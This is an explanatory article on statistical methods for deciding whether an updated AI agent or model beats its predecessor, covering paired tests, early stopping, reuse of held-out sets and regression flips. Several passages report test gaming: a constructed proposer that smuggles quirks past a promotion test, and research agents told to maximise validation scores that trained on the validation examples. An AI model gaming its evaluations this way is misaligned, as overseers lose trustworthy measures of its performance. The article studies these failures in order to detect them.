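A two-sided 5% test needs about 2,030 tasks. If the policies were tested on separate samples, even the one-sided test would need about 6,400 tasks for each policy.

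With 1,000 tasks, the retailer has only about a 63% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. Suppose that one in ten of its candidates has such a gain and the others are exactly as good as the incumbent. The one-sided test would pass 6.3% of all candidates correctly and 4.5% by mistake, so about 42% of the promotions would be false, far more than the 5% that many people would expect.

Gains detected with a small test set also tend to be overestimates. With 1,000 tasks, the candidate needs a measured gain of about 1.7 points to pass the one-sided significance test. If its true gain is 1 point, every passing result will overstate it.

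Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 6,400 tasks, four times as many as a 2-point gain. The number also rises with the disagreement rate. If a retrained candidate disagreed with the incumbent on 30% of tasks, the team would need about 4,600 tasks to detect a 2-point gain. A small prompt edit that changes few outcomes would need fewer tasks. The team can estimate the disagreement rate on its development set, though the rate may be different on the gate tasks.

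The Python library *evalci* (2026) estimates either the number of tasks needed or the power of an existing test. Its basic formula treats the two models' results as independent, so it usually overestimates the number of tasks needed for a paired test. Its simulation can allow for some tasks being harder for both models.

While training a search agent by reinforcement learning, Verma chose between saved versions by testing each on about 36 questions per dataset, which he later realized was too few. With 36 questions, each answer changes the pass rate by 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for a pass rate near 50% extends about 16 points either side.

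When he retested one leading version on 500 questions per dataset, its score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on TriviaQA and from 41.7% to 35.0% on Natural Questions, whose questions come from web searches. Some versions with similar scores changed places. The overall favourite stayed first, so the small test had some value, but it was too imprecise for many of the choices he had based on it.

Using more questions narrows the interval, but the interval doesn't account for changes in the test itself. Verma has two sets of results for that favourite, both with 500 questions per dataset, and its average is 30.8% in one and 23.1% in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The two tests may have differed in their questions, the tool's description, the method of extracting answers or the state of the search index, and he hasn't found out which.

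*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) reports gains of 4 and 5 tasks (8 and 10 percentage points) on a set of 52 coding tasks, each from a single run. Even if the improved agent still passed every task its predecessor passed, the sign test would give p-values of 0.06 and 0.03. If the 4-task gain came from 6 newly passed tasks and 2 newly failed ones, its p-value would be 0.14. The paper leaves the variation between runs to future work.

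### What to repeat, and which claim it supports

Repeating a test can mean repeating different parts of it, and a team that repeats the wrong part can very precisely measure something it didn't intend to measure.

| What the team adds | Variation it measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| More customers, with each customer's tasks kept together | Differences between customers | The candidate serves this kind of customer better |
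| More attempts at the same tasks | Randomness in the policies' behaviour | The candidate does better on these tasks on average |
| More training runs with different seeds | Luck in training | The training method tends to produce better candidates |

The retailer's interval of 0.4 to 4.4 points assumes that the 1,000 tasks are independent, but they might come from 250 customers with four tasks each. If the candidate is better at handling one customer's unusual delivery address, it may win all four of that customer's tasks for the same reason, so those wins are not four separate pieces of evidence.

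Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let dᵢ꜀ be the difference on task i from customer c, and let d̄ be the average difference. Miller's formula for paired results is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ꜀ (Σᵢ (dᵢ꜀ − d̄))²).

The calculation adds up each customer's deviations before squaring them, so the variance is larger when a customer's deviations tend to go in the same direction. If every customer has m tasks and the differences within a customer have a correlation of r, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)r times as large. With four tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.2, it is about 1.6 times as large. The retailer's interval would then run from −0.1 to 4.9 points and no longer exclude zero.

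Miller measured how much clustering affects the standard error of a single model's score on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Because the effect varies so much between benchmarks, a team has to calculate it for each one.

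Typical pipelines for evaluating language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the retailer's standard error was 40% too small, its interval should run from −0.9 to 5.7 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two. Averaging over repeated attempts at each question, or rollouts, reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

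The retailer can measure its prediction noise by running the incumbent twice on the same tasks. Suppose the two runs disagree on 6% of them, and the candidate is equally variable. Prediction noise then accounts for 0.06 of the variance of 0.103, and data noise for the remaining 0.043. If each policy attempts every task K times, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √((0.043 + 0.06/K) / 1,000).

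With five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval extends 1.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.0 for one attempt each. More attempts at the same tasks could not reduce this below 1.3. One attempt at each of 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.9, so new tasks are better if the team has the resources to write them. Treating five attempts at 1,000 tasks as 5,000 independent results would wrongly give the same 0.9.

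Comparing the incumbent with itself also checks the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a comparison, between two samples from the same model. If these comparisons often show a statistically significant difference, the standard errors are too small or something in the test changes between runs.

Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its answers, unless the model will run at that temperature in use. If a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another, then at a temperature of zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same.

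Variation between training seeds matters if the retailer wants to know whether training on customer ratings works in general. A different seed changes the order of the data and the replies that the model tries, and may produce a noticeably better or worse agent. The number of runs needed for each of two training methods is about

2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points. At 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, he would need 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and nearly 100 for 2 points. He withdrew an earlier claim that a model compressed to 4 bits matched the quality of its 16-bit version, because it rested on a single run.

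Promotion doesn't require all these runs, because the retailer will release only one set of weights. If that candidate is better, it doesn't matter that another training run might have failed. Likewise, Fan and colleagues' thousands of attempts support the claim that their edited agent improved. They are little evidence about how often the method will produce another good edit, because the agent kept only one edit in four sessions of self-editing.

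### Stopping early with PACE

The interval and the sign test assume that the team fixes the number of tasks before looking at any results. If the team instead checks after every 50 tasks and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate rises above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a lead to appear by chance. But stopping early would save a lot of work when a candidate is clearly better.

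*PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation; ZayxShawn, 2026) adapts an existing statistical method to this problem. The method treats the test as a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1.

1. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both pass or both fail, the wealth stays the same.
3. If only the candidate passes, the system multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ. If only the incumbent passes, it multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ. The bet λ is the fraction of the wealth at stake, and ZayxShawn sets it to 0.5.
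4. The system promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false promotion. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

When the policies are equally good, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5. The average multiplier is 1, which makes the bet fair. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without ever going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds however often the team checks the results, so the team can stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

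The retailer's candidate has 64 wins and 40 losses. With a bet of 0.5, its wealth after all 1,000 tasks is

1.5⁶⁴ × 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.17,

far below 20. The wealth shrinks even though the candidate wins more often than it loses, because a bet of 0.5 needs wins in more than 63% of the disagreements to grow over time. The candidate won 61.5%. A smaller bet would have suited it better, but even the best constant bet, 0.23, which the team could know only afterwards, would have ended at about 16.

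The order of the tasks can change the decision, even though it doesn't change the final wealth. If the candidate won the first eight disagreements, its wealth would reach 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 and the system would promote it, perhaps after about 80 tasks, regardless of later wins and losses. The team therefore has to fix a random order in advance, rather than reshuffling the tasks until the wealth crosses the threshold.

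Related tasks can also cause a false promotion. If the first eight tasks are near-identical and come from one customer, a candidate that is no better overall could win all eight through a single advantage. The guarantee requires that each new disagreement have at most a 50% chance of favouring such a candidate, whatever happened before. After seven wins on near-identical tasks, the chance of an eighth is much higher than 50%. Treating each customer's tasks as one bet would help.

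The sign test gave p = 0.012 on the same results, but PACE would probably reject the update. The two tests can disagree because PACE sacrifices some power to allow early stopping, and its bet was too large for such a narrow lead. If the retailer has already run all 1,000 tasks and planned to look at the results only once, the sign test is the better choice.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed edits to their prompts, and the decision rule used 40 school mathematics problems to evaluate each edit. ZayxShawn then checked the decisions on a separate set of 120 problems. The usual "greedy" rule accepted any edit that raised the score on the 40 problems.

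In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it would bring a large improvement. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose 57 points under both rules. For the largest model, it rose 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy rule, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that this difference could be due to chance. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

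In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and kept accuracy within about a point of where it started.

These results are a good reason not to promote a policy just because it scores higher. They are weaker evidence for PACE, because a paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments. ZayxShawn argues that PACE works better than this test when the number of tasks is badly chosen, but the published table on this point compares PACE only with the greedy rule.

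With so few tasks, PACE needs large gains to work. With a bet of 0.5, a candidate must at some point lead by at least eight tasks, or 20 percentage points on a set of 40. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted improvement to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while the greedy rule gained all 18. The experiments also covered only prompt edits and one family of models, with three to five runs in each condition. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a system that tests hundreds of useless edits can still expect to accept some of them.

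### When a real gain is too small to matter

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and practically significant if it is large enough to justify acting on it. With 100,000 tasks and the same disagreement rate, a gain of 0.3 points would have an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. The retailer could be confident that the candidate was better and still decide that the gain wasn't worth a week of engineering work.

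The interval is more useful here than the p-value because it can be converted into a range of additional successful conversations. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and the gate tasks represent them well, a gain of 2.4 points means 2,400 more successful conversations each month. The true figure could plausibly be from 400 to 4,400.

Suppose the retailer decides in advance that switching is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 1 point. The candidate's estimated gain is (2.4 − 1) / 1.02 = 1.4 standard errors above that margin, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The evidence that the candidate is better by more than 1 point is weaker than the fairly strong evidence that it is better at all. If switching takes almost no money or effort, a margin of zero may be reasonable.

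A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two policies are equally good. If a cheaper candidate scores 0.5 points below the incumbent, with an interval of −3 to 2 for the difference, it could plausibly be 3 points worse. To call the two equivalent, the team should choose a range of acceptable differences before the test, such as −1 to 1, and require the whole interval to fall inside it. Even then, similar averages could hide serious failures on particular kinds of task, so those tasks need their own tests.

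## How many candidates can be judged on the same held-out set?

The p-value of 0.012 for the retailer's candidate is valid only if the team chose that candidate before opening the gate set and tests no others. Most teams have several candidates, test again the next month, and use earlier results to decide what to try. Sun and colleagues distinguish three sources of false promotions in this process: selection among candidates, repeated testing, and adaptation to earlier results.

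Choosing the highest scorer from several candidates favours lucky ones. Suppose the retailer tests five candidates that are all exactly as good as the incumbent. If their errors are independent, the best of them will appear to lead by about 1.2 points on average, and there is a 23% chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test. The risk also grows with repeated testing. A team that tests one candidate a month for 20 months, none better than the incumbent, has a 64% chance of at least one false promotion.

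A Bonferroni correction handles both problems by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Five candidates a month for 20 months make 100 tests, so each candidate needs a p-value below 0.0005 to keep the total chance of a false promotion under 5%. This works even if the candidates resemble each other, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

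The correction assumes that each test has its stated error rate, which is true only if the gate tasks had no influence on the candidate. Adaptation breaks this assumption. Suppose the gate set contains 1,000 refund requests, half of which the agent should approve. A developer writes 101 rules that each approve or refuse a refund based on a scrambled version of the order number. Every rule is useless and gets about half of new requests right. After seeing the scores, the developer keeps the rules that scored above 50%, reverses those below, and combines them into a final rule that follows their majority vote.

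The final rule will score about 60% on the gate set but will be right only half the time on new requests. Each kept or reversed rule does slightly better than chance on these 1,000 requests, and the vote adds these advantages together. A Bonferroni correction for all 102 tests would require a score of only about 55%, so the useless rule passes easily. The correction accounts only for the 102 rules that the developer tested, but the scores could have led the developer to build any of 2¹⁰¹ final rules.

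Replacing the scores with a pass or fail doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the developer used the scores only to check whether each rule was above 50%.

According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the possible error with k candidates and n test cases grows like √(log k / n) if the candidates are independent of the test set. A strategy much like the refund example can make it grow like √(k/n). In that case, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 would multiply the possible error by 10 rather than 1.4.

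### Thresholdout and the Ladder

One way to limit adaptation is to restrict what developers learn from each test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. In the retailer's case it would work like this:

1. The developers submit a candidate. The keeper calculates its score on data the developers can see and on the gate set.
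2. If the two scores are close, the keeper only confirms that they are close.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the keeper returns the gate score with random noise added, and counts this answer against a limit.

With a threshold of 3 points, a candidate that scores 76% on the visible data and 75% on the gate set would get a confirmation. One that scores 82% and 74% would get a noisy version of its gate score, such as 73.4%. The developers learn about the gate set mainly when they have overfitted the visible data.

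The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which means that changing any single item in the data would barely change how likely the procedure is to give any particular answer. Developers therefore learn almost nothing about any one task, so they can't fit their candidates to it. For independent samples, Dwork and colleagues show that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developers overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. The retailer can't work out from these growth rates alone how many candidates it can test with 1,000 tasks.

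The noise makes small differences harder to measure, and developers who often overfit will soon reach the limit. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) make this objection and propose returning only pass or fail. They argue that until a candidate passes, every answer is "fail", so the developers could have written the same list of candidates in advance by assuming that each one would fail. An ordinary correction for the number of tests therefore works until the first pass, and the guarantee holds if the search stops after a few passes.

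Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many models and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder stores the best score so far and publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats the stored one by a set margin. If the best score is 70% and the margin is 1 point, a model that scores 70.6% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, and one that scores 72.4% appears as 72%.

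The Ladder would have blocked most of the attack with the refund rules. Among 101 useless rules in random order, only about five would beat the previous best, even if no margin were required, so the developer would learn little about the rest. But the Ladder also doesn't register small improvements, and its guarantee covers only the best score on the leaderboard.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that returns only one bit, which is whether the model improved on the best so far. If a search makes at most T submissions, the first always counts as an improvement, so the j-th improvement could have come about in at most C(T − 1, j − 1) ways. With error δⱼ allotted to it, the best model's score on n test cases is within

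√(ln(2 × C(T − 1, j − 1) / δⱼ) / (2n))

of its true performance. With 1,000 tasks, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and a total error of 5%, this is 5.3 percentage points at the first improvement and 10.5 at the seventh. A sharper formula for pass/fail scores can halve these margins, but they would still be too wide to confirm a gain of 2.4 points. Comparing two policies on the same tasks gives more precision, and the next method combines this with the same kind of counting.

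### How REUSE counts possible histories

Sun and colleagues call their method REUSE, short for Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution. In each round the developers or an automated proposer submit K candidates, and the keeper compares them with the incumbent on the same gate set as before. The keeper returns only the promotion decision, much as in SEAL.

Suppose K is 1. The gate set had no influence on the first candidate. The second candidate may depend on whether the first was promoted, so there are two possible second candidates and four possible third ones. The gate tasks help to determine which of these the proposer submits, but what the proposer would submit after any given series of decisions can be worked out without looking at the tasks. A sign test is therefore valid for each possible candidate, and the keeper can correct for all the comparisons that could have happened.

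By round t, if there have been p promotions, they could have happened in any p of the previous t − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ.

With one candidate per round, there are 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible histories before round 20, but only 969 contain exactly three promotions. REUSE divides the error according to the number of promotions, so a search that rarely promotes a candidate needs a much smaller correction.

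For a total error of α, each comparison in round t after p promotions gets

δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹).

The extra K accounts for selection among the current round's candidates. The weights wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divide the error among rounds and numbers of promotions, and each set sums to 1. Summing δ over every candidate, history and round cancels the denominator and leaves at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the search is a true improvement.

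REUSE normally spends half of δ on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. With α = 0.05 and one candidate, the first round gets

δ = 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0125,

so the sign test has a level of 0.00625. The retailer's candidate fails, because its p-value is about 0.012. It would have passed if the team had committed to a single test at the 5% level. It would also have narrowly passed if the team had decided beforehand to spend nearly all of δ on the sign test. The weights and the split can suit the team's plans, but the team has to fix them before it uses the gate set.

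In round 20, after three promotions, the allocation is

δ = 0.05 / (420 × 20 × 969),

or about 6 in a billion, and the sign test gets half of that. This is less drastic than it looks. If the policies again disagree on 104 tasks, a candidate needs 66 wins and 38 losses in the first round, and 82 wins and 22 losses in round 20. The allocation is two million times smaller, but the required lead only rises from 28 tasks to 60. Still, a lead of 60 tasks is 6 percentage points, and few updates to a mature customer-service agent will improve it that much.

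The guarantee requires an independent random sample of the intended tasks, and the sample can't have influenced the starting policy, the development data or anything else the proposer uses. The retailer's 60 leaked tasks would violate these requirements. So would several tasks from each customer, unless the test treats each customer's tasks as a unit. The decisions must also be the only information the test reveals. If a developer hears that a candidate "failed on exchanges", the number of possible histories is larger than the formula assumes.

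A proposer that follows the rules can still exploit a method that raises its threshold too slowly. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that adds a different neutral quirk to each candidate, along with a small real improvement where the threshold requires one. When a candidate is promoted, the proposer learns that the gate set happens to favour its quirk. After enough promotions, it combines these quirks into a candidate that passes the test but is no better than the incumbent. They prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow about as fast as it does in REUSE to prevent this. The proof uses continuous scores, so it doesn't cover every pass/fail rule.

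### What happened in the forest-cover experiment

The forest-cover experiment compared REUSE with simpler rules. Each rule had 30 runs at each evaluation-set size, with 200 rounds per run and up to eight proposed changes per round. Final gains are in percentage points of accuracy on separate data.

| Promotion rule | False promotions (2,000 examples) | Final gain (2,000 examples) | False promotions (10,000 examples) | Final gain (10,000 examples) |
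|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni correction | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

An ordinary paired test removed about 95% of the false promotions, although it made no correction for selection, repetition or adaptation. With 10,000 examples, it also gained as much as REUSE. The Bonferroni rule had no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptation. With 2,000 examples it was too strict to make much progress, but with 10,000 it nearly caught up. The experiment doesn't show that adaptation causes false promotions that a simple correction would miss, so the case for REUSE's more elaborate correction depends on the proof.

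REUSE also had an advantage over the other rules because it first screened candidates on the 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that already looked convincingly better. In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, it used the evaluation set an average of 4.3 times per run and promoted 2.9 candidates. The Bonferroni rule allowed for 1,600 tests per run. When Sun and colleagues made a version of REUSE test a candidate in every round, it averaged only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Much of REUSE's success seems to come from using the evaluation set so rarely.

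Screening alone didn't prevent false promotions when the development set was small. In ten runs that screened candidates loosely on 500 examples, REUSE's test rejected all 9 useless candidates and accepted 47 real improvements. A version without the test made 6 false promotions.

The false promotions did little damage in this experiment. Promoting the highest-scoring candidate gave the same average final gain as REUSE, and the worst single promotion under that rule lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. After 200 rounds, the final gain measured on the reused evaluation set was too high by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 points with 10,000.

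These results may not carry over to large agents. The proposer could change at most two settings at a time in a small classification program, whereas an agent's prompt and code can be changed in practically unlimited ways, which makes it easier to fit particular tasks. The classifier's predictions were fixed, while an agent may act differently on each attempt. The starting program was also easy to improve by about 7 points, which may not be true of a mature agent. Sun and colleagues describe coding agents and language-model training as a next step.

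### Why benchmarks often survive reuse

Researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years without the overfitting that the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019 that looked for it. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

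The lower scores on the new image sets could mean that the new images are harder. Overfitting would more likely have changed the order of the models, since later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. But a reliable order among models built over several years doesn't mean that every small improvement between them was real.

Similarity between models may explain part of this. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models agree on almost every image, a test set that overstates one's accuracy will overstate the other's by nearly the same amount, so testing the second model adds little to the chance of a misleading score.

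With 50,000 test images, the standard correction for multiple comparisons allows about 257,000 models to be tested before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity between models allows roughly four times as many. Both figures apply only to models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for models chosen in response to earlier results, but it holds only if all the models a developer might have tried are similar enough.

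The retailer's two policies agree on 89.6% of tasks, but would agree on only 59% if their results were independent. Small edits to the same agent should therefore overfit more slowly than the refund rules, which had nothing in common with each other.

### Can a short note reproduce the improvement?

Bertran and colleagues suggest that benchmark results hold up because successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the resulting method might be "use a smaller batch and a different optimiser". Relatively few descriptions are that short, so they leave little room for details that only help on one test set.

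They tested this with research agents built on Claude Opus, on eight datasets ranging from census records to image generation. An explorer agent tried to improve a model and saw the model's scores on a validation set. Another agent then summarised the explorer's method in a short prompt. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only the prompt, the training data and some starter code, and tried to build an equally good model.

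With prompts of at most 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had improved on its best score. For one language model with about 30 non-default settings, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8. With an empty prompt, reproducers matched only the explorers' first attempts, so the prompts contained useful information.

In another experiment, the explorer received the one-bit feedback described earlier rather than scores. It did as well or slightly better on separate data for all eight datasets. This suggests that precise scores didn't help these agents much, so a team may lose little by withholding them.

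The mathematical guarantee for a short prompt is much weaker than these results. A prompt of B tokens from a vocabulary of V gives a margin of error of

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 32 tokens, a hypothetical vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The better evidence is that validation scores stayed close to scores on separate data throughout the searches.

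Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

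Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorers at every one of these 38 points, and at 6 of the other 64. This is good evidence that the test catches blatant overfitting. But training on the validation examples is contamination, which is much easier to detect than slow adaptation to scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a candidate whose gain is overstated by one point.

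The retailer could use the same idea before an important promotion. Someone writes a two-line note about the update, such as "ask for the order number first and offer an exchange before a refund", and a developer who has never seen any gate results builds a new candidate from it. If this candidate improves about as much as the original, the gain probably doesn't depend on quirks of the gate set. If it doesn't, the note may have left out something important.

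Information can also get through if the language model's pretraining data included the benchmark, because even a very short prompt could then help the model recall an answer. Bertran and colleagues argue against this possibility because their agents improved gradually and did worse with very short prompts, but they recommend newly collected data as a stronger check.

### How far the evidence conflicts

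The theory and the benchmark studies can both be true, because the theory describes the worst an adaptive search can do and the studies describe what searches usually did. The refund developer built the final rule specifically to exploit the scores, while most researchers try methods they have some independent reason to expect will work.

The two bodies of evidence also measure different things. The benchmark studies mostly test whether a final score is about right or whether better models still rank higher, while a promotion decision depends on whether each candidate improves on the current policy. In the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 examples, promoting the highest-scoring candidate produced a gain of about 7 points. The reused set overstated that gain by less than half a point, yet 19% of the promotions were false. A few large improvements produced most of the gain, and the reused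 set measured those well, but it was much worse at distinguishing small improvements from changes that did nothing.

The size of the held-out set also matters. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, and Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. The retailer has 1,000 tasks and is looking for gains of 1 or 2 points, so the ImageNet results shouldn't reassure it much. It can worry less about a candidate that leads by 15 points.

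The results would really conflict if a search that received only ordinary scores, and wasn't designed to cheat, still produced a large false gain on a big test set. None of these studies found such a case, but they mostly cover researchers and agents trying standard methods. An automated optimiser with thousands of attempts and strong pressure to raise one score may behave more like the refund developer, so a team that runs one has more reason to take on the extra burden of a formal guarantee.

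### Fewer tests, less feedback or more data

The most efficient remedy is to use the gate set less. A team can compare all its candidates on the development set and test only the best one on the gate set, so the gate set isn't used to choose among them. The team should record every test, including failures, because correcting for multiple tests requires the true count.

Giving less feedback also takes little effort, but it makes debugging harder. Noisy or rounded scores are a compromise, but REUSE's calculation doesn't cover them. Sun and colleagues leave richer feedback to future work.

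Using new tasks for every test prevents any adaptation, because earlier results can't contain information about unused tasks. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) sets out how much data this takes. To measure one model's score to within ε with error probability δ, a simple bound requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples. For T models with a new test set each, the total is T × ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²).

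With ε = 3 points, δ = 0.05 and 20 candidates, the differences are large. The figure for pass/fail feedback comes from applying the same bound to every possible sequence of decisions.

| What the team tests | Total tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 2,000 |
| 20 candidates, all fixed in advance, on one set | 3,700 |
| 20 candidates, each chosen after seeing earlier pass/fail results, on one set | 9,800 |
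| 20 candidates, each on a new set | 74,000 |

These figures are for measuring each policy's score separately, so a paired comparison would need different numbers, but they show why reuse is attractive. Hubis and colleagues' system, ease.ml/meter, tracks how often developers have used a test set and signals when they need a new one because the required accuracy can no longer be guaranteed. Hubis and colleagues report that this can take about a tenth as much test data as using a new set for every model.

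Repeated testing needs a correction even when the tasks are new. With the same weights for each round, the twentieth test of a single candidate would have a significance level of 0.05/420, or about 0.0001, which is still far less strict than REUSE's 3 in a billion. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) likewise combines fresh paired tests with an error budget for the whole search, and adds a separate allowance for differences between the test tasks and real use.

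The retailer could get many of the benefits of these remedies by combining them. It could screen candidates on the development set, submit one a month to the gate, report only whether it passed, and replace the gate tasks every few months with recent conversations. No earlier candidates will have been tested on the new tasks, but the team still has to divide its total allowed error between the old set and the new one.

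A separate audit set can show whether a year of promotions has improved the agent, although it doesn't prevent false promotions. The retailer should use it to compare the current agent directly with the agent from a year ago. This works better than adding up the evidence for each promotion, which subtracts a margin of error for every comparison instead of just one. In Sun and colleagues' results with 2,000 examples, the separate lower bounds for each promotion added up to an average guaranteed gain of 0.92 points, while a direct comparison with the starting program guaranteed 3.10. The actual gain was 7.02.

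If the audit shows no improvement and the team uses the audit tasks to find out which promotion went wrong, it needs new tasks for the next audit.

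## How does a regression suite show what an update has broken?

The retailer's candidate passes 64 tasks that the incumbent fails, but fails 40 that the incumbent passes. The sign test compares only these two totals. A regression suite is for examining the losses themselves, because a better answer about delivery for one customer doesn't help another who can no longer get a refund.

### Counting negative flips

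Each of the 40 losses is a negative flip, a test case that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong. Researchers use two definitions of the negative flip rate. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, divide the flips by all the test cases, which gives the retailer

40 / 1,000 = 4.0%.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, do the same. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases that the old model got right:

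40 / 700 = 5.7%.

The 4.0% is the share of all tasks that get worse, while a customer whose request the incumbent handles well faces a 5.7% risk of a worse result. Multiplying the 5.7% by the incumbent's pass rate of 70% gives the 4.0%, so the two rates differ most when the incumbent often fails. This table gives both rates for some published updates.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Flips, share of all cases | Flips, share of old successes |
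|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (Sheng and Lu) | MMLU-Pro, exam questions | +2.1 points | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | +0.2 points | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large (Xie and colleagues) | QQP, spotting duplicate questions | +0.4 points | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| BERT-base with a new random seed (Xie and colleagues) | MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another | −0.3 points | 3.6% | 4.2% |

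The gain in average accuracy is a poor guide to how many individual answers changed between right and wrong. Qwen3 correctly answered about 430 exam questions that Qwen2.5 had missed, but it missed 365 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. One of those 365 was which animal is the loudest on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer scored as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Some of these flips are due to chance rather than lost ability. Sheng and Lu also used GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which the models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the old model has guessed correctly and the new model also guesses, the new one will be wrong three times out of four. A high flip rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the update has broken anything.

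Tasks without a single right answer have a similar problem. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and counted any drop in score as a flip. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, 49% of the summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. Many of those drops were probably too small for a reader to notice. A team that scores conversations on a scale should decide beforehand how large a drop counts as a flip.

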